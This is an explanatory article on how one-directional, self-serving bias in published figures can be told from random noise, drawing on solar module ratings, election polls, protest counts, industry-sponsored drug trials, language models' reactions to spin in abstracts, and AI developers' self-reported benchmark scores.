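# Detecting One-Directional, Self-Serving Bias in the Sources AI Models Learn From

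## What a one-directional error is and how it can be told from noise

A one-directional error, or directional bias, is an average error in published figures that favors the publisher. Companies publish figures about their own products, campaigns about their own support and governments about their own economies, and all of them get some figures wrong. Averaging many reports reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that lean the same way. This matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn from huge collections of text in which interested parties describe themselves. A source can be skewed without the model learning the skew, and a skew in either the source or the model may be impossible to detect.

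Metrology, the science of measurement, has long distinguished systematic error from random error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably, and metrologists generally assume that it averages out to zero. Directional bias is a systematic error whose direction also serves someone's interest. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error that benefits nobody, but the same error in a butcher's scale would be directional bias because the butcher would gain from it.

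### A data sheet with its errors on one side

The number that matters most to a buyer in a solar module's specification table is its rated power under standard test conditions, which the manufacturer supplies. Fraunhofer ISE's *Solar module output often overstated*, a press release from a German solar research institute, compares such ratings with the institute's own calibration laboratory results, using 1,034 measurements on modules from 15 manufacturers. Up to 2016 the average gap stayed below one percent, and the laboratory on average measured slightly more power than the manufacturers had promised. Then the gap changed sign and grew. In 2023 modules fell about 1.3 percent short on average, and hardly any beat their rating. The average shortfall for 2024 was 1.2 percent. A later notice, Fraunhofer ISE's *Interlaboratory comparison demonstrates highest precision in PV Module power measurements*,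 puts the median for 2025 at roughly 1.4 percent.

A buyer could attribute a gap of that size on a single panel to chance. Across many modules, the direction of the gaps distinguishes bias from noise, because if the ratings were merely imprecise, a good share of modules should exceed them, as many did before 2016. Small gaps also add up to a large shortfall. Fraunhofer ISE calculates that if the sample represents the German market, the 2024 shortfall on 16.2 gigawatts of new modules comes to about 195 megawatts, the nominal output of one of the country's largest solar parks.

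### The error model

A simple equation captures the difference between this kind of error and ordinary imprecision:

report = true value + β·d + random noise

The interest direction d is +1 if a higher figure serves the publisher, −1 if a lower one does, and 0 if the publisher has no stake. For example, d is +1 for a module maker reporting rated power and −1 for a ministry reporting unemployment. β is the size of the lean, in the same units as the figure. Publishers lean by different amounts, so β is best read as an average across them. The signed error is the report minus the true value. It is positive in the solar data because the ratings exceed the measurements.

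Suppose the true value is 100, the bias β is 5, every publisher gains from a higher figure, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a reader averages n reports, the standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from the value it settles towards, is 10 divided by the square root of n. The standard error is 2 with 25 reports and 1 with 100, but both averages centre on 105.

The usual way to express confidence in an average is a 95 percent interval, about two standard errors on either side. Without bias, such an interval would contain the true value 95 times in 100. With β at 5 its performance gets worse as the evidence piles up:

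| Reports averaged | Standard error | Interval when the average is 105 | Chance that an interval contains 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 85.4 to 124.6 | 92% |
| 4 | 5 | 95.2 to 114.8 | 83% |
| 25 | 2 | 101.1 to 108.9 | 29% |
| 100 | 1 | 103.0 to 107.0 | 0.1% |

A single report's interval is usually wide enough to include the truth despite the bias, but combining a hundred reports with the same bias narrows the interval so much that it almost certainly excludes the truth. The political scientist Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), warns that when election polls are biased in the same direction, combining them raises a reader's confidence in a biased number.

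### Why agreement proves nothing when everyone leans the same way

The reader in that example cannot discover the problem from the reports. If every publisher has d = +1, the reports centre on the true value plus β. They would scatter around 105 with a standard deviation of 10 whether the true value was 105 with no bias, 100 with a bias of 5, or 90 with a bias of 15. More reports give a more precise estimate of the sum but cannot separate the true value from the bias. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which arises when different states of the world produce identical data. The same problem limits any algorithm that infers a source's reliability from its agreement with other sources.

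In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise* (2021) on Maria Shriver's website, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein illustrate the difference between one-directional error and noise with a shooting target viewed from behind. The holes show which teams shoot in a tight cluster, but nobody can tell whether a cluster is near the bull's-eye, because it is out of sight.

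A statistician can get an answer by assuming something about β in advance. *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a polling model that assumes a pollster's lean is most likely under two percentage points either way. That is reasonable for pollsters, but if a single β is common to all the reports and the reader has no other knowledge of the true value, the calculation leaves the assumption about β unchanged.

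Comparing reports with one another can reveal differences between publishers, but not an error they all share. Jackman analysed 66 polls from five organisations on the 2004 Australian federal election, covering more than 72,000 interviews. He modelled each poll as the true level of support on that day, plus a constant lean for the organisation, plus sampling noise. Differences between organisations accounted for 41 percent of the variation in their estimates, so a reader could see during the campaign that one ran lower than another. Nobody could see how far the group as a whole was from the truth. Jackman could estimate that only after the election, by anchoring the model to the conservative Coalition's 52.74 percent of the vote between the two main parties. He writes that the model "unravels" without this anchor. Before the election, he had tried a version that assumed the polls were collectively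 right, but the result showed that the five organisations had understated the Coalition by 2.8 points on average.

Much published text can't be checked against a later outcome, as a poll can be checked against an election result. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which presents a tool for tracking slant in news coverage, notes that bias implies a true value and that news articles mostly lack one. The tool is therefore designed to find differences between publishers, or within one publisher over time. These differences can show relative slant, but not a lean that all the publishers share.

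### Measuring against a reference

The most direct solution is to have someone without the publisher's interest measure the same quantity as a reference. Subtracting the reference from the report removes the true value and leaves β·d plus noise. Averaging the signed errors then measures the bias, whereas averaging the pooled reports produced false confidence. In the worked example, if the reference has negligible error, 25 signed errors average about 5 with a standard error of 2, and 100 signed errors reduce the standard error to 1.

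The reference must itself be reliable. For its solar module data, Fraunhofer ISE kept only measurements commissioned by clients other than the manufacturer, since a manufacturer could choose good modules to send in. The researchers also excluded modules that were defective or not new. The laboratory compares its readings every year with those of Germany's national metrology institute, and in December 2025 the two deviated by less than 0.15 percent on average from their common reference value, according to Fraunhofer ISE. A shortfall of 1.4 percent is much larger than that deviation, but a bias of 0.1 percent would be too small to distinguish from it.

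An election result is a weaker reference because it measures opinion on one day, while the polls cover months. To correct the polls from earlier in the campaign, Jackman had to assume that each polling organisation's lean stayed constant, and he contacted all five to check that they had not changed their procedures.

### Publishers who want opposite things

Sometimes no reference value exists, but two publishers report the same quantity and gain from errors in opposite directions. Suppose one overstates the true value by a bias β and the other understates it by the same amount. Apart from noise, their reports differ by 2β and the midpoint is the true value. If the true value is 100 and β is 5, the reports centre on 105 and 95, and a reader can estimate both the bias and the true value from them without measuring the quantity independently.

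This works only if the two biases are equal in size. If the first publisher leans by 5 and the second by 1, their reports centre on 105 and 99. The midpoint is 102, and half the difference is 3, which is the average of the two biases but correct for neither publisher.

French street protests provide a natural experiment because unions gain from a large turnout, the government gains from a small one, and both publish counts. The Local (2023) reported that the Interior Ministry counted 80,000 people at a Paris march against pension reform on 19 January 2023, while the CGT union counted 400,000. Since 2018, a group of French media organisations has also paid for a third count by the firm Occurrence, which uses images of the crowd and an algorithm. For another Paris march, against President Macron, The Connexion's *Protests against Macron spread across the country* gives 21,000 from the police,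 80,000 from the CGT and 31,700 from the independent count. The midpoint of the police and union figures is 50,500, about 59% higher than the independent count. If the independent count is right, the union overstated turnout by about 48,000 and the police understated it by about 11,000.

The true number may not even lie between the organisers' and the police's figures. ANSA's *Parigi guerra di cifre sul corteo fra 500 000 e 55 000* (2023) reports that on 31 January 2023 the CGT announced half a million marchers in Paris, the police 87,000 and the firm Occurrence 55,000. If Occurrence was right, the police overcounted, against the government's interest. This is plausible because officers count rows of ten marchers from several points, average the counts and add 10 percent for error. The news site Mediapart's own count of a 2010 protest was also lower than the police's. Still, The Local notes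 that critics call Occurrence's method imprecise and have accused the firm of links to Macron's party. Because its independence is disputed, its count can't fully settle whether the police overcounted.

Economists have studied more generally when competition between rival interests reveals the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can withhold facts but whose claims a decision-maker can verify. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what each party wants may not need competition, because they can draw inferences from what a party leaves out. For a less sophisticated one, competition is not generally enough, though it can help a lot if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) models two news sources that slant towards rival political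 parties. Both have the same incentives, including a loss of credibility for extreme slant, and the reader does best to divide attention equally between them. This result depends on the symmetry between the sources, which the French unions and police do not appear to have.

Commercial rivals do not usually count as opposed publishers, since each reports on its own product, where its d is +1. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works well exceeds 0.5. Each firm sells to 25 percent of patients if neither lets them learn whether its drug suits them, and to 34 percent if both do. But a firm that reveals this alone sells to 20 percent while its rival sells to 40,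 so neither reveals it. If each firm can also reveal facts about the other's drug, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

### Gaps that selective reporting leaves

A publisher can also skew the record by publishing only favourable results, even if every figure is accurate. Suppose the true value is again 100, every study is honest, and the publisher suppresses each result below 100. The resulting distortion is proportional to the noise, so published results average about 108 for small studies with a noise level of 10 and about 101.6 for large studies with a noise level of 2.

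That pattern is visible in a funnel plot, a chart with one dot per study, the result on the horizontal axis and the precision on the vertical. Honestly reported results form a symmetrical funnel, with the precise studies clustered at the top and the small ones scattered widely to both sides at the bottom. When small unfavourable studies are missing, one lower corner is empty. A reader can also estimate the true value by extending the trend to zero noise. In the example, a line through 108 at noise 10 and 101.6 at noise 2 reaches 100 when the noise is zero.

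A funnel plot needs studies of different sizes, and it assumes that without bias, small studies would find the same effect as large ones. That assumption can fail, because a small trial that enrols only the patients most likely to respond can find a bigger effect that is real. A funnel plot also can't detect a constant β, which shifts the whole funnel sideways and leaves it symmetrical.

*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) establishes a harder limit for a related method, which looks for selection in the histogram of t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) across a literature. Without p-hacking, each t-statistic equals a true effect plus noise drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true effects follow the same bell curve, and every researcher runs two analyses and reports the larger result, a simple form of p-hacking (trying several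 analyses and keeping the one that looks best). Each reported t-statistic is then one draw from the curve, the effect, plus the larger of two other draws, the noise. A literature without p-hacking would have the same histogram if each true effect were the larger of two draws and the noise were a single draw, so no test on the histogram can tell the two literatures apart.

In another of his examples, researchers halve their standard errors in a field where no effect is real. A third of the results are then statistically significant, instead of the expected 5 percent, and the histogram matches that of a field with honest researchers and many real effects. As in the "truth 105 or bias 5" problem, the results alone don't show whether the cause is bias or a real effect.

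Some selection is visible in a histogram of test statistics. When researchers retry only after an insignificant result, the histogram jumps at the significance threshold, and honest reporting cannot produce such a jump. Faridani built a test that measures how far an observed histogram is from the nearest one that honest reporting could produce. It found distortion in all four research designs he examined, using 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in top economics journals, but none in 17,680 t-statistics from large medical trials. The economics finding is much stronger than the medical one, because a histogram can look clean even when there is selection, if the selection leaves no trace or is too mild to detect with that sample size.

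### Interest, quality and intent

A simpler test compares publishers that have an interest in the result with publishers that don't, but it mismeasures bias when the interested publishers' products really are better. Firms put money behind products that they expect to work. Suppose the products that firms back have a true value of 103, the others have a true value of 100, and the firms inflate their reports by 2. The firms' reports then average 105 and the independent ones average 100. A reader who attributes the whole gap to bias would estimate the bias at 5, more than twice its true size. Every comparison of sponsored with independent drug trials faces this problem. The solar study avoids it by comparing each module's rating with a measurement of the same module, so quality cancels out.

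Selection by expected quality can also be impossible to see in a histogram of published results. In one of Faridani's examples, half of all true effects are negative, and a journal publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that its true effect is positive. The histogram of published results is then identical to that of a field in which every true effect is positive, even though a third of the published results have negative true effects.

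A positive β means that errors favour the publisher on average, which can happen without any intent. A company may recheck disappointing results but accept pleasing ones at once. The method used can also push errors in one direction. In Jackman's data the largest errors came from a self-selected internet poll (5.7 points too low for the Coalition) and a mostly face-to-face one (4.9 points), while the three telephone polls were low by about 1.3 on average. The Columbia post *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* attributes most pollsters' leans to differences in data collection and adjustment, and finds no reason to suspect politics. These pollsters may well have d = 0 in the model even though their errors shared a direction, so a common direction is not enough to establish that interest caused the errors.

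Even the solar gap may have a partly physical cause. *Statistical Trends in Nominal vs. Measured Performance of PV Modules* (Kräling, Philipp and Kaiser, 2025) reports that some newer modules gain power on first exposure to light, whereas older types lost it, and suggests that time in dark storage may account for part of this. If so, a module fresh from a warehouse could measure somewhat low even if its maker rated it fairly. The institute's press release, however, describes a tendency towards "optimistic" ratings. The measurements fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would take other evidence, such as the makers' own test records. The error can be corrected without that evidence, since the JCGM definition allows the causes of a systematic error to be unknown, and anyone who knows the size of the error can subtract it.

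### How a language model meets a source

Subtracting β·d requires knowing d, and the three routes by which a model takes in a source differ in how much information they give about d. The first is pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to predict each next word fragment in an enormous collection of text. Because the aim is to match the text, a true value affects the model only through what people wrote about it. If a thousand pages repeat a vendor's figure of 105 and three give a laboratory's figure of 100, a model that predicts those pages well will mostly predict 105. Many of the thousand pages will also omit the vendor's name because it was lost in copying.

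Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with answers to imitate or pairs of answers with a human's preference marked. Each example has more influence than in earlier training, and the selection can reflect the chooser's own interests. A company that trains a product assistant on its own brochures supplies examples that all have d = +1.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The publisher's name often comes with the page, so the model may be able to work out the interest direction and discount the figure. It can compare that figure only with the other pages the search returns. If five pages all trace back to one press release, their figures agree because they share the same d.

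## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Researchers have measured directional bias more thoroughly in drug trials than anywhere else. A drug's manufacturer often pays for its trials and gains if the drug looks good. Most trial reports name their funder, so anyone can compare the results of sponsored and independent trials. Scholars have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

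### Sponsored trials against independent ones

Guidelines still rely on *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and four colleagues. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers collected 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

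Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results (how well the product worked) 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 of the papers). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). For harms, the reviewers had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others.

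These ratios measure how often studies favoured the sponsor, not how far they leaned. Nineteen papers compared effect sizes, but their data and results varied too much for the reviewers to combine. The review therefore gives the direction of the lean but no value for β.

The reviewers' search ended in 2015, yet *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, cites their ratio of 1.34 as evidence on industry funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* is newer and narrower, covering 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are an unrepresentative sample, though, because a striking success probably attracts citations whoever paid for it.

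The pattern has exceptions. In animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, independent researchers found larger benefits than sponsored ones did, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The sponsored studies still reached conclusions that favoured the drug more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for the independent studies, though that difference could just about be chance.

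Companies can reply that they fund trials of drugs they expect to work. The Cochrane comparison can't rule out this explanation, because the two groups of trials did not always test the same drugs against the same alternatives. The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results is therefore stronger than the comparison supports.

Sloppy research is a less likely explanation. Medical reviewers use standard checklists to assess whether patients were assigned to drugs at random, whether recruiters could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report omits planned outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on most of these points, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. It concluded that there is an industry bias that the checklists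 don't explain.

### How a careful trial can favour its sponsor

The checklists mostly cover whether a trial was run fairly, with little on whether the comparison itself was a fair choice. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues looked for unfair choices in 33 industry-funded reports. The trials compared second-generation antipsychotics, a group of newer schizophrenia drugs, directly with one another.

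The clearest examples concern the dose of the rival drug. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders with no added benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors consistently gave higher doses of risperidone in their trials, and some allowed up to 12. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose. The speed of the increase also matters, because doctors have to raise the risperidone dose gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength, so a short trial may end before risperidone has had time to work.

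A sponsor can also favor its drug through the choice of patients and outcomes. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several newer drugs were first tested against it, and a trial that admits patients for whom risperidone has already failed puts it at a disadvantage. Researchers seldom reported whether they excluded such patients. A sponsor can also pick an outcome on which it already knows its drug does well. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial about weight gain that compares a drug with little effect on weight to one known to increase it. Some trials are designed only to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival, and the researchers choose how much worse it can be. In two such trials, a drug could pass with just over 60 percent of its rival's effect.

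Even after the data are in, a company can choose how to analyze and report them. When patients drop out, analysts can carry each one's last score forward to the end of the trial, or they can count only the patients who stayed. If the first method showed no significant difference, a report could present the second in detail. Reports often gave results that were unfavorable to the sponsor's drug one short sentence at the end of the results section, or left them out.

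The last problem is spin, wording that makes a weak result sound good. The Cochrane reviewers found some evidence of it, as results and conclusions agreed only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in independent ones.

Nobody knows how much each of these choices mattered. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, since only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show its effect. They judged most of the problems subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. They also say that industry trials often use better methods than independent ones. The nine independent trials in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group, which is often too few to detect a real difference.

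### When the winner changes with the sponsor

The antipsychotic trials are especially useful because several companies tested the same pairs of drugs. Two physicians who did not know who had paid for each trial read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on all 30. The abstract favoured the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials, and in 19 of the 21 that had passed peer review.

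Eli Lilly makes olanzapine (Zyprexa), and Janssen makes risperidone (Risperdal). According to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, olanzapine beat risperidone in all five trials that Lilly funded, but risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded.

Lilly's five wins are weak evidence of bias on their own, because if olanzapine really is better, it would also win most fair trials. But then it should keep winning when Janssen pays. Suppose olanzapine wins a fair trial with probability p. On average, Lilly's drug then wins a share p of Lilly's trials, and Janssen's drug wins a share 1 − p of Janssen's. If the companies run equally many trials, sponsors should win half of them on average, whatever p is. With five trials on one side and four on the other, and assuming the trials are independent, fair testing would give sponsors eight or more wins out of nine at most about 2 percent of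 the time, whatever p is.

An average of trials sponsored by one company can't separate the drug's merit from the company's bias, since both push the result the same way. When the rival sponsors the trial, the bias reverses while the drugs' relative merit stays the same. Commercial rivals usually aren't opposed publishers, but these companies are, because a head-to-head trial reports on both products at once. The argument that companies back good drugs therefore can't explain why each sponsor's trials favor its own product, since olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone.

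A drug could be better than its rival on symptoms and worse on side effects. If each company measured its own drug's strong point, the two would reach opposite conclusions without reporting any false numbers. The abstracts would still be biased about which drug a doctor should prescribe, but checking the figures wouldn't reveal it.

The drugs themselves also differ. The title of the paper by Heres and colleagues describes a circle in which each of three drugs beats the next, which is impossible in a ranking on a single measure. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants, using one symptom scale as the main outcome. On that scale, olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. These results support two of the title's three claims and contradict the third,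 that quetiapine beats olanzapine.

### Journals against the regulator's files

For antidepressants, bias in the published trials can be measured against the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA. The agency receives each protocol before the trial begins, so the company can't later hide the trial or swap its main outcome. Erick Turner's group used these records in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which compares the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what appeared in journals.

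The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals did not publish 22 of these, published 11 in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome, and published 3 with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51 percent positive. The published effect was 32 percent larger overall than the effect in the full FDA data, and 11 to 69 percent larger for individual drugs.

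As with the solar modules, quality doesn't affect this comparison, because the same trials are on both sides. The FDA files also show the limits of funding only promising drugs, since even the drugs in these files, which were all approved, failed about half of their trials.

The manufacturers ran the trials in the FDA's files, so any advantage from the choice of dose or patients appears in both the FDA's figures and the published ones, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. The comparison measures only the distortion added between the end of a trial and its publication in a journal. The 2008 study could not determine who added it. Companies may have withheld trials that failed, or journal editors with no stake in the drug may have rejected them.

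Much of this would have been invisible without the FDA's files. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots of the published results for 12 drugs, and none has the lopsided shape that missing studies are supposed to produce. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers a larger set of 105 trials. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of those 52. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. Another five articles reported the failure in the text but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Nobody could have identified the ten from the articles alone, which may be why the checklists that reviewers apply to published articles find so little.

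Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, under the same main title. The effect sizes below are the differences between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The percentage for older drugs is based on a slightly revised count.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials published as negative | 11% | 47% |
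| Effect size in the FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were published accurately. Of the 15 negative ones, six were never published, and five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone. Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine appeared in one article, which reached a significant result by handling dropouts differently than planned. Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two most recent drugs. They think rules on registering trials and posting results, introduced from 2005 onwards, played a major part in the improvement.

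The 0.05 figure is less firm than the 0.10. It disappears when the analysis is limited to doses the FDA clearly approved. That test is partly circular, though, because the agency approves the doses that succeeded, and successes get published. The team also had no suitable way to test whether the inflation was statistically significant. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) applied the same method to antipsychotics and found a smaller bias than for the older antidepressants.

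### What language models make of spin

Abstracts are free to read while many full articles are behind paywalls, so spin in an abstract is likely to reach a language model even when the full results don't. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how 22 models respond to this spin. The study used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of cancer treatments in trials that had failed on their main outcomes. Each was paired with a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one pair, a breast cancer drug delayed the disease no better than its comparator (P = 0.43). The original abstract describes the treatment as "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it, while the rewritten version concludes that it was not more effective.

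Each of the 22 models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating by 3.38 points. In the earlier study that supplied the abstracts, the same spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points, a smaller increase than for any of the models. The experts also rated the spun studies as less rigorous and less important, which suggests that they noticed a problem.

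The models' reaction may be partly reasonable. In another pair, about a test for cervical abnormalities, the spun abstract reports a favourable subgroup result (14.4 against 11.4 percent, one-sided P = 0.035), while the neutral version gives the overall comparison, which was not significant. Someone who sees only the subgroup result has reason to expect more benefit. But the experts read the same texts, so this can't explain the difference between their reactions and the models'.

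Yun and colleagues also asked the models directly whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67 percent of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 percent of the time. Spin still shifted the treatment ratings of models that scored above 80 percent more than it shifted the experts' ratings, so an inability to recognise spin can't explain the difference.

Spin also persisted when models simplified the abstracts. The researchers had every model rewrite the abstracts for a ten-year-old's reading level, then had three models rate the benefit based only on these summaries. Summaries of spun abstracts scored between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher, depending on the rater. No lay readers took part, and the raters are themselves susceptible to spin, so the experiment doesn't show how much the summaries would mislead a patient. It also doesn't show whether the models amplified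 the spin or merely passed it on.

A change of prompt helped a good deal:

| What the prompt included | Average effect of spin on the benefit rating |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract has spin | 2.59 |
| The correct answer on whether it has spin | 1.94 |
| A request to look for spin first and then rate | 1.14 |

The last prompt brought the models close to the human figure without giving them any new information. It did less well on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. There the effect of spin started at 1.99 points. Supplying the correct label worked best, cutting the effect to 1.05, but a user can only do that if they already know which abstracts are spun. The models' own verdicts made no difference.

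The newest models in this experiment are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and current ones may do better. The experiment also covers spin in general rather than company spin, because academic authors want positive findings too and the researchers did not separate the trials by funder.

### Whether models use funding disclosures

A model needs information about who paid for a trial to discount a sponsored result. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, recommends that authors disclose their conflicts of interest so that readers can judge matters such as the choice of comparator and selective reporting. Yun and colleagues used abstracts without author, journal or treatment names. Their models had to rely on the mismatch between the numbers and the wording, with little to indicate which conclusion would serve someone's interests.

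*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) estimates from surveys that people value a paper 39 percent less when they know it has a conflict of interest, compared with an otherwise identical paper without one. It reports that several other kinds of evidence, including simulations with language models, support the estimate. Models can apparently reproduce the human discount when the conflict is stated. The simulations do not show whether models apply one unprompted while summarising twenty trials, or whether they discount a person paid to recommend something.

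Finding disclosures of industry ties is the easier part of detecting bias. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes InfluenceMapper, which extracts declared interests from published studies. Its developers ran it on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. With a human classifying the output, they identified 320 companies or industry-funded bodies.

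Applying the same discount to every manufacturer-funded trial would be crude. In the antidepressant files, inflation was 69 percent for one drug and next to none for others, though all of them had commercial sponsors. A model can therefore learn d from a funding statement, but not β.

Models may also fail to act on a problem they notice. Heres and colleagues had criticised repeated reporting of the same trial among conference posters, where one trial could pass for several. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave such reports too much credit as separate evidence, even when they could recognise the shared origin. The test covered 14 hand-picked groups of sources, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reports something similar for 24 models, which, unlike human reviewers,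 showed no scepticism towards studies with design flaws.

Wording still affects how newer models judge claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares sweeping present-tense claims, such as "the treatment helps patients", with past-tense statements of what a study found. Laypeople rated the sweeping claims as more credible than biomedical researchers and psychologists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as more credible still.

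Removing the persuasive wording doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models bare experimental results from biology, one at a time, and asked after each how probable a hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but overall their probabilities scored no better than answering 50 percent every time. The models also tended to change their estimates more than the evidence justified. Further training on cases with known answers largely corrected a smaller model's probabilities. For drug trials, such answers exist mainly where a regulator has kept the full record.

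## Benchmark scores that AI developers report about their own models

AI developers also test their own products, and when they announce a new language model, they usually publish its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. High scores attract customers, so the interest direction in the error model is +1 on most benchmarks. Nobody keeps a complete record of these tests the way the FDA does for drug trials. But outsiders can run many of the same benchmarks on the same model, so a reference measurement is much easier to get than in medicine.

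### Seven scores on a science test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the scores that developers reported for eight models, each from a different developer, with scores it measured itself. The benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 graduate-level science questions. The group divided each gap by the standard error of its own score and found that none was statistically significant. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

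The tests don't justify that conclusion, because each one examines a single model. The standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a test would flag a developer's score only if it were too high by at least 4 points, and in some cases 6. Every developer could therefore overstate its score by 2 points without being flagged.

The direction of the gaps gives a more sensitive test. One model has to be left out, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for it and Epoch AI used a third party's result instead. These are the other seven:

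| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Six of the seven gaps are positive. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six or more being positive would be about 6 percent (8 in 128). The mean gap is 1.1 points. If the developers' scores are treated as exact, the standard error is about 1.0, which gives a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 3.1. That range includes both zero bias and a bias of 3 points. A true bias of 1 point would produce a significant result only about one time in six, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence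 that developers report accurately.

The standard errors may also be too large for comparing these scores. A model that gets 85 percent of 198 questions right has a standard error of about 2.5 points because a different 198 questions might have been easier or harder. But both scores in each gap come from the same questions, so most of that variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0, much smaller than the standard errors predict. If the standard error of the mean gap is calculated from that standard deviation instead, it falls to about 0.4, and the mean gap becomes statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02).

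Even then, the developers might not be the cause, because the table would look the same if the evaluator's setup scored every model a point too low. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison would miss a systematic error in its own method.

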